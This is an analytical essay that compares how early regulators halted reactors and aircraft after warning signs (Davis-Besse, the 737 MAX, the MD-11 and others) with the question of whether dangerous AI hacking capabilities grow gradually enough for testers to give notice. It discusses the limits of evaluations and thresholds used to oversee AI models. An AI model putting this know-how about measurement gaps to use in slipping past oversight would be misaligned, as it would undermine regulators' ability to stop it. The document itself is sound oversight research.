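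Under the NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007), the plant's owner assumes there is a crack all the way through the pipe wall, at the place with the worst combination of stress and material strength. The crack must be long enough to leak ten times as much as the smallest leak the plant's instruments can detect. The owner must then show that it is no more than half the length that would break the pipe during a severe earthquake. The factor of ten allows for errors, such as particles clogging the crack and making it leak less than calculated.

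Suppose the instruments can detect a leak of 4 litres a minute. The imagined crack must then leak 40 litres a minute, and engineers calculate that it would be 100 millimetres long. The pipe passes this part of the review only if it could survive a 200-millimetre crack. The time these margins provide depends on how fast the crack grows. Lengthening from 100 to 200 millimetres would take more than eight years at 1 millimetre a month, but about four days at 1 millimetre an hour.

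The NRC therefore excludes pipes that might fail in some other way, which limits the argument to pipes whose ways of failing engineers believe they understand. A sudden surge of pressure, known as water hammer, could break a pipe that had never leaked. Some metals are prone to corrosion that causes cracks under stress, and a crack that spread around the pipe faster than through its wall could become dangerous before any water escaped. The NRC also excludes pipes with a history of fatigue cracking.

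Unlike periodic inspections, leak detectors can monitor a pipe while the reactor is running. But someone still has to trace the leak and act on it, which the owners of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio failed to do for years.

The NRC trusts the warning enough to give up some physical protection, but not all of it. Once it has approved an analysis, the owner may remove the steel restraints that would stop a broken pipe from whipping about. The owner still needs an emergency cooling system and a containment building designed for a broken pipe, which would matter most if the warning never came.

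### Bringing a reactor up to power in steps

A new reactor has no history of wear to inspect, so its owner raises the power gradually and learns how the reactor behaves while a mistake would still release little heat.

Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, is a recent example. The NRC licensed the reactor in February 2012. Before the owners could load fuel, they had to complete every inspection and test in the licence to the NRC's satisfaction, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*. The NRC authorised fuel loading in August 2022. The chain reaction first became self-sustaining on 6 March 2023, and operators connected the reactor to the grid on 1 April. They paused at 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% of full power to test the reactor, its controls and its supporting systems, as World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 reaches full power*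 describes.

The reactor reached 90% power on 23 May, with about ten tests left before the final step, according to S&P Global. The operating company, Southern Nuclear, told the NRC in a letter dated 28 July that the tests were complete (*Completion of Power Ascension Tests*, 2023). Commercial operation began three days later (Southern Company, *Vogtle Unit 3 goes into operation*, 2023). The reactor took 147 days to go from a self-sustaining reaction to commercial operation. Before that, the owners had held a licence for eleven years without a working reactor.

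The regulator's main hold point came before fuel loading. Georgia Power, which owns part of the plant, told Utility Dive that the start-up needed no further NRC findings after that. The company decided when to move from 25% to 50% power, though the NRC could have ordered it to stop. OpenAI's check before internal use works similarly, since OpenAI gives its own approval. Southern Company had a reason to hurry, because it couldn't start recovering its costs from customers until commercial operation began. Its chief executive expected commercial operation to begin by the end of June, but it began a month later.

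Raising a reactor's power in steps can reveal faults that depend on heat, flow or vibration, but not how the metal will age over 20 years. Operators rely on later inspections for that.

### When inspectors are too slow

A chain reaction can change much faster than a pipe can corrode. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons usually emerge, and some of them split other nuclei. The power stays constant if each split leads on average to exactly one more, but rises with every generation of neutrons if the average is even slightly higher.

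Most neutrons from fission emerge almost instantly, and in a water-cooled reactor each generation lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons emerged that quickly and each fission led to 1.001 others, there would be 10,000 generations in a second, and the power would multiply by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. Neither a person nor a motor-driven control rod could keep such a reactor steady.

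What makes control possible is that about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late. They come from fragments of the split nuclei that first have to decay, which takes about 13 seconds on average. Although these delayed neutrons are rare, they greatly lengthen the average time between generations:

average time ≈ (0.9935 × 0.0001) + (0.0065 × 13) ≈ 0.085 seconds

If each split causes 1.001 more on average, the power now takes about a minute to double. A fuller calculation, which treats the faster and slower fragments separately, gives about 40 seconds. Operators and ordinary machinery can control a rise that slow.

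The delay helps only while the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons. If each split led to more than about 1.0065 others, the instant neutrons alone could sustain the growth, and the power could surge in a fraction of a second. Designers therefore limit how far any single change can push the reaction. They also design most power reactors so that the reaction weakens as the fuel and water heat up, so part of the correction happens before anyone notices a problem.

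Control rods stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Sensors continuously measure the neutron level and the temperature, pressure and flow of the water. If a reading passes a preset limit, an automatic system releases the rods. In a reactor like Vogtle 3, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the rods above the fuel, and cutting the current lets them fall into the core within a few seconds.

The response is fast because engineers and regulators agreed on the limits years earlier, so nobody has to make a decision during the emergency. Hillebrandt's proposed automatic stop for AI training runs would also rely on limits agreed in advance. It would also need an equivalent of the neutron sensor, an instrument that measures the dangerous quantity directly and often enough.

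Control rods can stop the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. A reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, about the size of Vogtle 3, still gives off roughly 220 megawatts just after shutdown and about 50 megawatts after an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down quickly and automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling, and the fuel in three of them melted.

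Inspectors check long before such an emergency that the sensors, rods and pumps would work. Wear on a pump can give months of warning, even though an accident that requires the pump would give far less. Fast automatic protection depends on these slow inspections to keep it reliable, and inspections alone could not stop a sudden surge.

### Faults that do not grow

A mistake in an aircraft's software doesn't get worse with use, so an inspector who measured the aircraft every month would not see any damage growing. The software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, before authorities grounded the type, did what its designers had written it to do, in circumstances they had not handled safely.

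Such a fault can still have a long lead time if an available test would have revealed it before the first flight. But repeating a test that missed it may not help. In the invented example, three inspections of a growing crack raised the chance of detection from 90% to 99.9%, partly because each was a fresh attempt. Engineers who run the same software test three times under identical conditions will usually get the same result each time, so they need a different test or a different person to think of what might go wrong.

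Cracks also tend to appear first in the aircraft that have flown most, which gives owners of newer ones some warning. When the FAA orders inspections for fatigue, it typically gives airlines 30 days to report any crack. It sometimes also asks for reports of inspections that found nothing, so that it can estimate how common the damage is. A software fault, by contrast, is present in every aircraft running the affected version, however new. Pilots may report odd behaviour before anyone is hurt, but the first clear sign can also be a crash.

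How soon a rare fault causes an accident depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault causes an accident once in a million flights, and each aircraft makes four flights a day. A fleet of 50 would take almost 14 years to complete a million flights, while a fleet of 5,000 would take 50 days. The accident could come on the first day in either case, but on average investigators of the smaller fleet have far longer to find the fault before it causes one. Delivering aircraft gradually can therefore provide time even when the fault gives no warning.

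## How early reactor and aircraft halts came

A crack may take five years to become dangerous, but inspectors can use that time only if they look in the right place and act on what they find. We can see from six halts, two involving reactors and four involving aircraft, how much of the available time people used. Each case has up to five dates: when the hazard began, when someone first recorded a sign of it, when someone could have acted, when the halt came and when the harm came. The third date is a judgement made with hindsight, so others might reasonably put it earlier or later.

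### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, looked into why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not prevented the damage. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the office's report, describes the damage as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

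The lid, called the vessel head, was a steel dome 15 centimetres thick. Control rods passed through it in 69 vertical tubes, or nozzles. The cooling water underneath contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. When this water leaks through a crack, it usually flashes into steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals. But if the acid stays liquid, it can eat away carbon steel at up to 10 centimetres a year, fast enough to go through the head in 18 months.

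The NRC and the plant owners knew this. Two other plants had found serious corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987, and in 1988 the NRC asked owners to confirm they had programmes to control it. According to the brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993 that plants would detect a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage, and the NRC agreed. This was the same kind of reasoning as "leak before break", and it depended on somebody noticing a very small leak.

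The NRC allowed a plant to lose up to 1 gallon (3.8 litres) of cooling water a minute from unidentified leaks. Until mid-1998, the Davis-Besse plant lost about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. FirstEnergy, the owner, repaired the valve in 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, at least two and a half times its old level. NRC staff knew about the increase but did not pursue it because the rate was far below the limit. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC's limit, set in 1973 to suit the instruments of the time, was 40 times that rate, so this leak alone could not breach it.

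Other signs were plainer. Before 1998 the air coolers in the reactor building seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times and came to treat this as routine maintenance. Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged so often that the monitors stopped working hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters also collected rust, which suggested that the acid was attacking steel. NRC inspectors recorded this and called it a "distraction to plant personnel". A FirstEnergy official says that during refuelling in 2000 he showed one of the NRC's two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector didn't remember seeing it, and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought it significant.

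The resident inspectors knew about nearly all these signs but did not understand them, and nobody told specialists elsewhere in the NRC who might have. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors, and its regional office was busy with plants that seemed worse. FirstEnergy had also delayed a modification that would have let people see the head properly. It did so for more than a decade, mainly because of cost, and people had to look through openings of 13 by 18 centimetres.

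Regulators and owners abroad made better use of the same warning. France required thorough nozzle inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation removed, and owners there began replacing vessel heads that showed signs of cracking. Japan replaced the heads it considered most at risk before anyone had found a crack in them.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Cracks in this direction are dangerous because a nozzle that cracks all the way around can shoot out of the reactor head. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when it planned to refuel.

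By mid-September NRC staff had concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five safety principles they were applying. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. But the NRC believed that ordering a shutdown for a leak required direct proof, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down. It therefore drafted an order saying that a hazardous condition might exist, and sent it to the agency's commissioners in late November. FirstEnergy then offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February and, until then, to run it slightly cooler and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days, though one of its officials called the measures "window dressing".

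The NRC had estimated the risk of waiting. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 1 in 370:

chance of core damage = 1/50 × 1/370 = 1 in 18,500 a year

The NRC estimated that the seven extra weeks added about a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage. Nuclear engineers whom GAO consulted pointed out that this calculation left out corrosion of the reactor vessel head. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) later put the added chance at 6 in 1,000. This is about 1,200 times the first estimate, though the two are not strictly comparable because the later one also covers faults in two emergency systems.

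FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February, and an inspection for cracks led workers to the hole on 7 March. The acid had gone through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining to hold back the water. Engineers had never meant the lining to bear the pressure, and it was bulging and starting to crack. The NRC gives the lining's thickness as about 9.5 millimetres, while one of GAO's figures is half that. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

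In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown, but stressed that this was very uncertain. On the shortest estimate, it would have failed in mid-April 2002, about two weeks after the shutdown date FirstEnergy had wanted. A failure might not have harmed the public, because the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. But GAO thought the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had failed too.

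The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was unbalanced and argued that a regulator has to rely on owners for complete and accurate information. But its own task force concluded that the damage had been preventable, according to the summary *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The halt came before any harm, but the NRC had sought it because of cracks and did not know about the hole.

### Five reactors in March 1979

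The NRC had acted much faster 23 years earlier, on evidence that was also incomplete. An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time, and both movements stress it. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, had calculated these stresses with a computer program that added them together with their plus and minus signs. If the sideways movement produced a stress of +10 and the vertical movement one of −8, the program gave a total of 2. That is correct only if the two peaks arrive together and pull in opposite directions, and the program did not take their timing into account. A common and more cautious method gives a much higher figure:

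√(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8

The error came to light in October 1978, according to a notice from the NRC (1979). Stone & Webster was reworking pipes at the Beaver Valley reactor in Pennsylvania for an unrelated reason, and a newer program predicted much higher stresses than the old one. A pipe designed using the old program's result could be far too weak. On 26 October the owner told the NRC about a separate mistake in a hand calculation, but could not say why the two programs disagreed. NRC staff asked repeatedly but did not get an explanation, partly because they had not seen the computer runs.

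The owner finally explained the difference on 8 March 1979. The next day, the NRC learned that the same error affected four other reactors. Its staff worked through the weekend at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston and found excessive stresses even for earthquakes that might well occur during a plant's lifetime. Such an earthquake could have broken a cooling pipe and disabled the systems meant to deal with the break. On 13 March the NRC ordered all five reactors to shut down within 48 hours, although one was already out of service for repairs.

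It therefore took 133 days to understand the sign, five more to decide on a halt and two more to carry it out. Engineers had reanalysed only part of the piping by then, but the NRC thought it prudent to assume that safety margins were too small until they had checked the rest. In 2001, by contrast, it wanted proof that Davis-Besse was leaking. The length of the 1979 halts varied by plant. Denton (1979), the official in charge of reactor regulation, wrote that the NRC had lifted the order on the Maine Yankee plant on 24 May, after 72 days.

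Still, this is weak evidence that inspectors catch slow damage. No routine inspection found the error, which had been in the Beaver Valley calculations since at least 1974 without getting worse, and an earthquake could have struck at any time during those years. The NRC has also rarely ordered plants to shut down. GAO counted one such order for an operating plant between the agency's founding and 2004, though its count omits the orders of 1979. The one it counted was at Peach Bottom in 1987, where inspectors had caught control-room staff sleeping.

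### Four aircraft

The Boeing 787 entered service in October 2011 with lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Four days later the FAA announced a review of the design, while US officials assured the public that the aircraft was safe. On 16 January another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States that day, nine days after the Boston fire, although nobody had died.

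Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the second failure. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of even one failure by then would have been only about 1 in 200 (52,000 ÷ 10,000,000). The first failure, the fire in Boston, was therefore already good evidence that the estimate was wrong, and the FAA could have acted nine days sooner. All Nippon had also replaced ten of the batteries in 2012 because of problems with them, which was an earlier but weaker sign.

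The first clear sign of the 737 MAX's fault was the crash of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for when the software wrongly pushes the nose down. An FAA analysis dated 3 December estimated that, without a correction, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

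The second crash came 97 days after the estimate. At the estimated rate of one crash every two or three years, the chance of a crash in any 97-day period is about one in ten, and it should have been lower while the fleet was still small. So either the FAA was unlucky or its estimate was too low. Either way, its staff had recognised the danger and estimated its size, and the agency chose to accept the risk for a few months.

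The MD-11 is the only one of the four whose fault grew slowly, as metal fatigue. UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 carrying cargo, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The engine hung from a pylon whose rear mount held a ball-shaped bearing in a steel ring between two metal lugs. FlightGlobal's *Boeing flagged MD-11 pylon bearing concerns years before UPS crash* reports that fatigue had cracked one of the lugs and produced about 75% of the ring's broken surface. The rest of that surface formed when the ring snapped under load.

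Boeing had written to airlines on 7 February 2011 about four earlier failures of the ring on three aircraft, according to Austrian Wings' *Absturz der MD-11F von UPS* (2026). It told them to check whether pieces of the ring were sticking out, as part of visual inspections normally done every 60 months. It recommended a redesigned bearing when one needed replacing, but still let airlines fit the old kind. It also told them that a broken ring would not endanger the flight.

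The manufacturer had classed the lugs as secondary structure since 1990, meaning it judged that their failure would not be catastrophic. A safety engineer explains in AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* that mechanics tend to inspect such parts less often. The bearing is also hard to examine closely without removing the engine. Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that UPS never required the detailed inspections that would have found the problem. UPS replies that Boeing had wrongly called the failure harmless and that the inspections were never compulsory.

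At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged they had not realised a broken bearing could lead to broken lugs. In July the NTSB's final report was still several months away, so it remained unsettled how much blame each party bore. A former investigator told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all contributed.

The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November 2025, four days after the crash and 14 years and nine months after Boeing's letter. Visual checks were due every 60 months, so mechanics would have had at least two chances to examine each aircraft in that time. The part that failed at Louisville may have cracked only in the last few of those years, but earlier failures had already shown that the design was prone to cracking. The FAA could have ordered closer inspections or the new bearing in 2011 without grounding the aircraft.

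The last case began a few days before the Louisville crash. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Several people were injured, but nobody died. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November it told airlines to act immediately, and the European regulator ordered them to correct the fault before the aircraft flew again. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft. On most of them, mechanics only had to reload an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

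The order came 29 days after the incident. If each of the 6,000 aircraft made four flights a day, they made about 700,000 flights in that time. Finding the cause presumably took much of the 29 days. Once Airbus had an explanation, the halt took a weekend, because airlines already had a safer version to go back to.

### Faults found in time

Five of these six cases are famous because something went visibly wrong, so they make inspection failures look more common than they are. For example, the six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer are little known outside the industry. They had the same kind of cracked and leaking nozzles, and their owners found the damage but no hole comparable to the one at Davis-Besse.

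GAO also reported that the operator of a US nuclear plant typically wrote several thousand reports a year about conditions that needed attention. At 3,000 for each of the 65 sites then operating, the total would be almost 200,000 a year. Most were about minor matters, but the volume made the serious ones harder to spot, and inspectors at Davis-Besse did not have time to follow up every report.

In a typical year the FAA issues several hundred airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or replace something, or occasionally to stop flying. They usually follow a crack found in maintenance, a manufacturing error or a minor incident, and airlines often have months to comply. The FAA therefore acts before a crash far more often than after one. But the number of directives does not show how many dangerous faults the FAA missed, and in 2011 it issued none that would have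 dealt with the MD-11's bearing.

Since 1979, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program has ranked reactor events by how likely they would have been to cause severe core damage if other equipment had also failed. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if it estimates that chance at one in a million or more.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 formal event reports that plants submitted in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 after a first reading and studied the other 24, nine of which were precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began, and no US reactor suffered core damage in that time. Two losses of outside power accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk.

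Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were lasting faults, and the plants had run with them for between 92 days and a year, with a median of 96 days. Six of the eight concerned emergency diesel generators, which supply electricity when the grid fails, or the equipment that supports them. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for example, a generator failed during a routine 24-hour test, and the NRC counts 94 days of exposure to the fault. The test revealed the fault, but only after the plant had relied for about three months on the grid and its other equipment not to fail.

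These figures support the usual belief that people find most faults before they do harm. They also support the view that safety margins prevent some of the harm that early warning is credited with preventing, because a plant that can run for three months with a broken generator has other means of protection. But the figures include only faults that somebody noticed. The NRC began rating plants by colour in April 2000, and according to GAO it gave Davis-Besse only green ratings, the best available, until workers found the hole in March 2002.

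### Where the time went

In four of the six cases, the halt came before anyone died. Damage grew slowly in only two of the six, Davis-Besse and the MD-11. At Davis-Besse the halt came perhaps two months before the vessel head would have failed, and for the MD-11 it came four days after the crash. So the halt came in time in only one of the two cases where damage grew slowly, and there the inspectors were looking for something else. Judging by the routine figures, the normal success rate appears to be much higher, but it cannot be calculated from them.

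Operators could almost always stop quickly, and the long delays came before the halt. The NRC gave five reactors 48 hours to shut down, and airlines could ground a fleet in less. At Davis-Besse, the NRC took roughly three years to see the nozzles as urgent and about six more months to negotiate a shutdown date. The MD-11 delay came entirely from a wrong belief about what a broken bearing could do. The FAA understood the danger of the 737 MAX within 35 days of the first crash, then waited 97 days for the software fix.

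The speed of the damage had little to do with how quickly people acted. The 787 and the A320 gave hardly any physical warning, yet both were halted within a month because a burning battery and a sudden dive are hard to dismiss. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI regulator, since even a short lead time may be enough if the sign is unmistakable and someone has the power to act within days. But the first incident happened to be mild in both cases, whereas the first 737 MAX incident killed 189 people.

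The table gives the dates for all six cases. The last column shows the response time, from the first recorded sign to the halt.

| Case | Hazard began | First recorded sign | Someone could have acted | Halt | Harm | First sign to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | By early 1998 | Mid-1998, higher leakage | 2000, rust on the vessel head | 16 February 2002 | None; the head might have failed from April 2002 | About 3½ years |
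| Five reactors | By 1974 at Beaver Valley | October 1978 | 8 March 1979 | Order of 13 March 1979 | None | About 4½ months |
| Boeing 787 | October 2011 | 7 January 2013 (battery replacements in 2012) | 7 January 2013 | 16 January 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | 9 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX | May 2017, entry into service | 29 October 2018 | 3 December 2018 at the latest | 13 March 2019 | 189 deaths in October 2018, 157 in March 2019 | 135 days |
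| MD-11 | By 1990, original design | By 7 February 2011 | February 2011 | 8 November 2025 | 15 deaths on 4 November 2025 | 14 years 9 months |
| Airbus A320 | When airlines installed the software | 30 October 2025 | Once Airbus had found the cause, by 28 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | Injuries on 30 October 2025, no deaths | 29 days |

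## Whether AI capabilities rise gradually or in jumps

Engineers can estimate how many flights an aircraft can make before a crack becomes dangerous because they have watched cracks grow in the laboratory. There is no agreed growth rate for an AI model's skill at breaking into networks, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether such skills grow steadily at all. If they do, testers can estimate when a skill will become dangerous, but otherwise there may be no usable sign until the model already has the dangerous ability.

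### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and the first to succeed at some of them had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone extrapolating from the smaller versions' scores would have predicted that the larger one would fail too.

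Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. If the correct sum is 4,812 and a model writes 4,813, all-or-nothing marking gives it zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 90% of the apparent jumps occurred under two strict marking rules.

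The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each one:

chance of completing the attack = (chance of success per step)^32

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average attempts per completed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | About 1,260 |
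| 90% | 3% | 29 |
| 95% | 19% | 5 |
| 98% | 52% | 2 |

If an AI's success rate on each step of an attack rises by one percentage point a month, a tester who scores individual steps sees steady progress from 80% to 98% over 18 months. A tester who counts only completed attacks sees a success rate of just about 3% after ten months, then a rise to about 52% over the next eight. In the tenth month, 20 attempts would still have a 50% chance of all failing.

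The score for individual steps is therefore much better for forecasting. After a few months, a tester could extend the trend to estimate roughly when the model would complete half its attacks. But an attack that fails at step 31 may do little damage, so the harm can still arrive suddenly even if the skill grew steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding gives more warning only if somebody has broken the dangerous task into steps and is scoring them.

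Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes only 3% of its attacks, but in 50 independent attempts it has an 83% chance of completing at least one. If attempts are cheap and failures go unnoticed, the model is dangerous even while its completion rate looks negligible.

The steps may not all improve together, either. Suppose a model succeeds 99.9% of the time at 31 of the 32 steps but can't do the last one at all. Its average success per step is about 97%, and it never completes an attack. When it learns the missing step as well as the others, its average rises by only three points, to 99.9%, while its completion rate goes from zero to 97%. Partial credit would not have warned the tester about this jump. To predict it, the tester would have to identify the missing step and track the model's progress on it separately.

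### Forecasting from smaller models

Before paying to train a large model, developers have tried to forecast its abilities from smaller ones. If such forecasts worked for dangerous abilities, the first usable sign could come before the large model's pretraining began. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a common two-stage method. Researchers first predict the large model's loss, then convert that into a predicted score on a particular task. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, and it tends to fall smoothly as more computing is used for training.

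The second stage is the difficult one. In Chen and colleagues' version of the method, the conversion covers only the range after an ability has emerged. A regulator might use it to predict how quickly a model that had started to succeed at hacking would improve, but not when the first success would come. Another version involves training a "ladder" of small models of increasing size and extending the trend to the large one. This has worked well on tests in which the model ranks a few given answers, but attacking a network is a very different task.

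Other methods are designed to detect weak signs of an ability that ordinary tests score as zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews one called PassUntil, which in effect keeps sampling a model's answers until one is right. In the 32-step example, a tester who made 100 attempts with the weakest model would probably record no successes. With more attempts, the tester would find that this model succeeded about once in 1,260 attempts, and that stronger models succeeded about once in 29 and once in 5. The review also covers work by Snell and colleagues, who trained small models further on a task so that the ability emerged earlier. They used the shift to predict when larger models would gain the ability without the extra training.

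Forecasts of this kind often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a reanalysis of existing data in which performance followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. The paper agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that a different measure can remove some jumps, but notes that others remain "stubbornly emergent". Some scores rise and fall as models grow. Forecasts that work for about 40% of tasks may still help a company plan its spending, but a regulator would need to know in advance whether hacking is one of the predictable tasks.

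Chance also makes small models less informative. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small models with 154 published checkpoints for each training run. At each model size, it compared ten runs with different random starting points and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely answer to a simple repetition problem was correct. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs succeeded and others never did.

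The researchers used all-or-nothing scoring, so the probability of the correct answer may have risen gradually before it became the most likely answer. But the scoring can't explain why some small models never learned the task while others of the same size did. A developer who trains one small model and finds no sign of an ability may have had an unlucky run. Several small runs would give a more reliable forecast and would still cost little compared with training the full-sized model.

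### The evidence for a gradual rise

Broad measures of recent models show fairly steady progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one scale, so researchers can compare models that were given different tests. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, the most talked-about model of 2026, scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, roughly in line with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates as the trend since September 2024.

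However, the trend has changed once, with Epoch AI finding that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index also averages many skills, so it can hide a jump in one of them. This makes it better evidence about AI progress in general than about any particular danger.

A more concrete measure comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a California nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long human experts take to complete each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take an expert an hour, although it may do them much faster or slower than the expert. To cover a wide range of ability, METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts spend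 eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* describes a January 2026 update that found much faster growth from 2024 on, which METR estimated as a doubling every 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were closer to four months.

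Doubling times translate directly into notice. Suppose a regulator thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and sets a warning threshold at 10 hours. The horizon has to double twice to get from one to the other:

notice = 2 × doubling time

That gives 14 months of notice at the original rate, eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, and just under six months at the fastest estimate. All three are much longer than the 35-day response in the invented case at the start. Even at the fastest rate, smooth growth would leave time for a halt if the dangerous skill followed the general trend and testers could measure it.

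The result depends heavily on the chosen level of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon (the length of task it completed half the time) of about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That was a record at the time, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone interested in replacing an employee might care most about the 80% figure and conclude that little had changed. The 50% figure matters more for judging the threat from criminals, who can tolerate failed attempts.

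By spring 2026, models had also become too capable for METR's tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the invented case, testers would see a model pass the 10-hour warning threshold but could not tell whether it had reached 16 hours or 40. Aircraft inspectors would have the same problem if their gauge could only measure cracks up to 16 millimetres and the critical length was 32. METR can add longer tasks, but someone has to write them and pay experts to spend days on each.

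### The evidence for jumps between models

The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend too. If a danger threshold were two doublings away, regulators would have 16 months of notice under the first estimate and a little over nine under the second. A regulator who had planned around the first would have over six months less than expected if the second were correct, even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

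The institute also tests models on an imitation company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. The ability appeared suddenly if measured by completed attacks, but the institute had also been counting steps, and that count showed earlier models getting further into the network. With a fixed amount of computing for each attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

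The number would still have been a poor guide to the date. It rose by about eight steps in 18 months, and at that pace the average model would have needed another four years to reach the end:

(32 − 9.8) ÷ (8.1 ÷ 18) ≈ 49 months

The first complete attack came two months later. The two results aren't quite comparable, because an average hides the best attempts and a model may get further if testers let it use more computing power. Still, a regulator who extended the trend line would have expected years of notice. The steps showed early that the danger was coming but gave very little indication of when.

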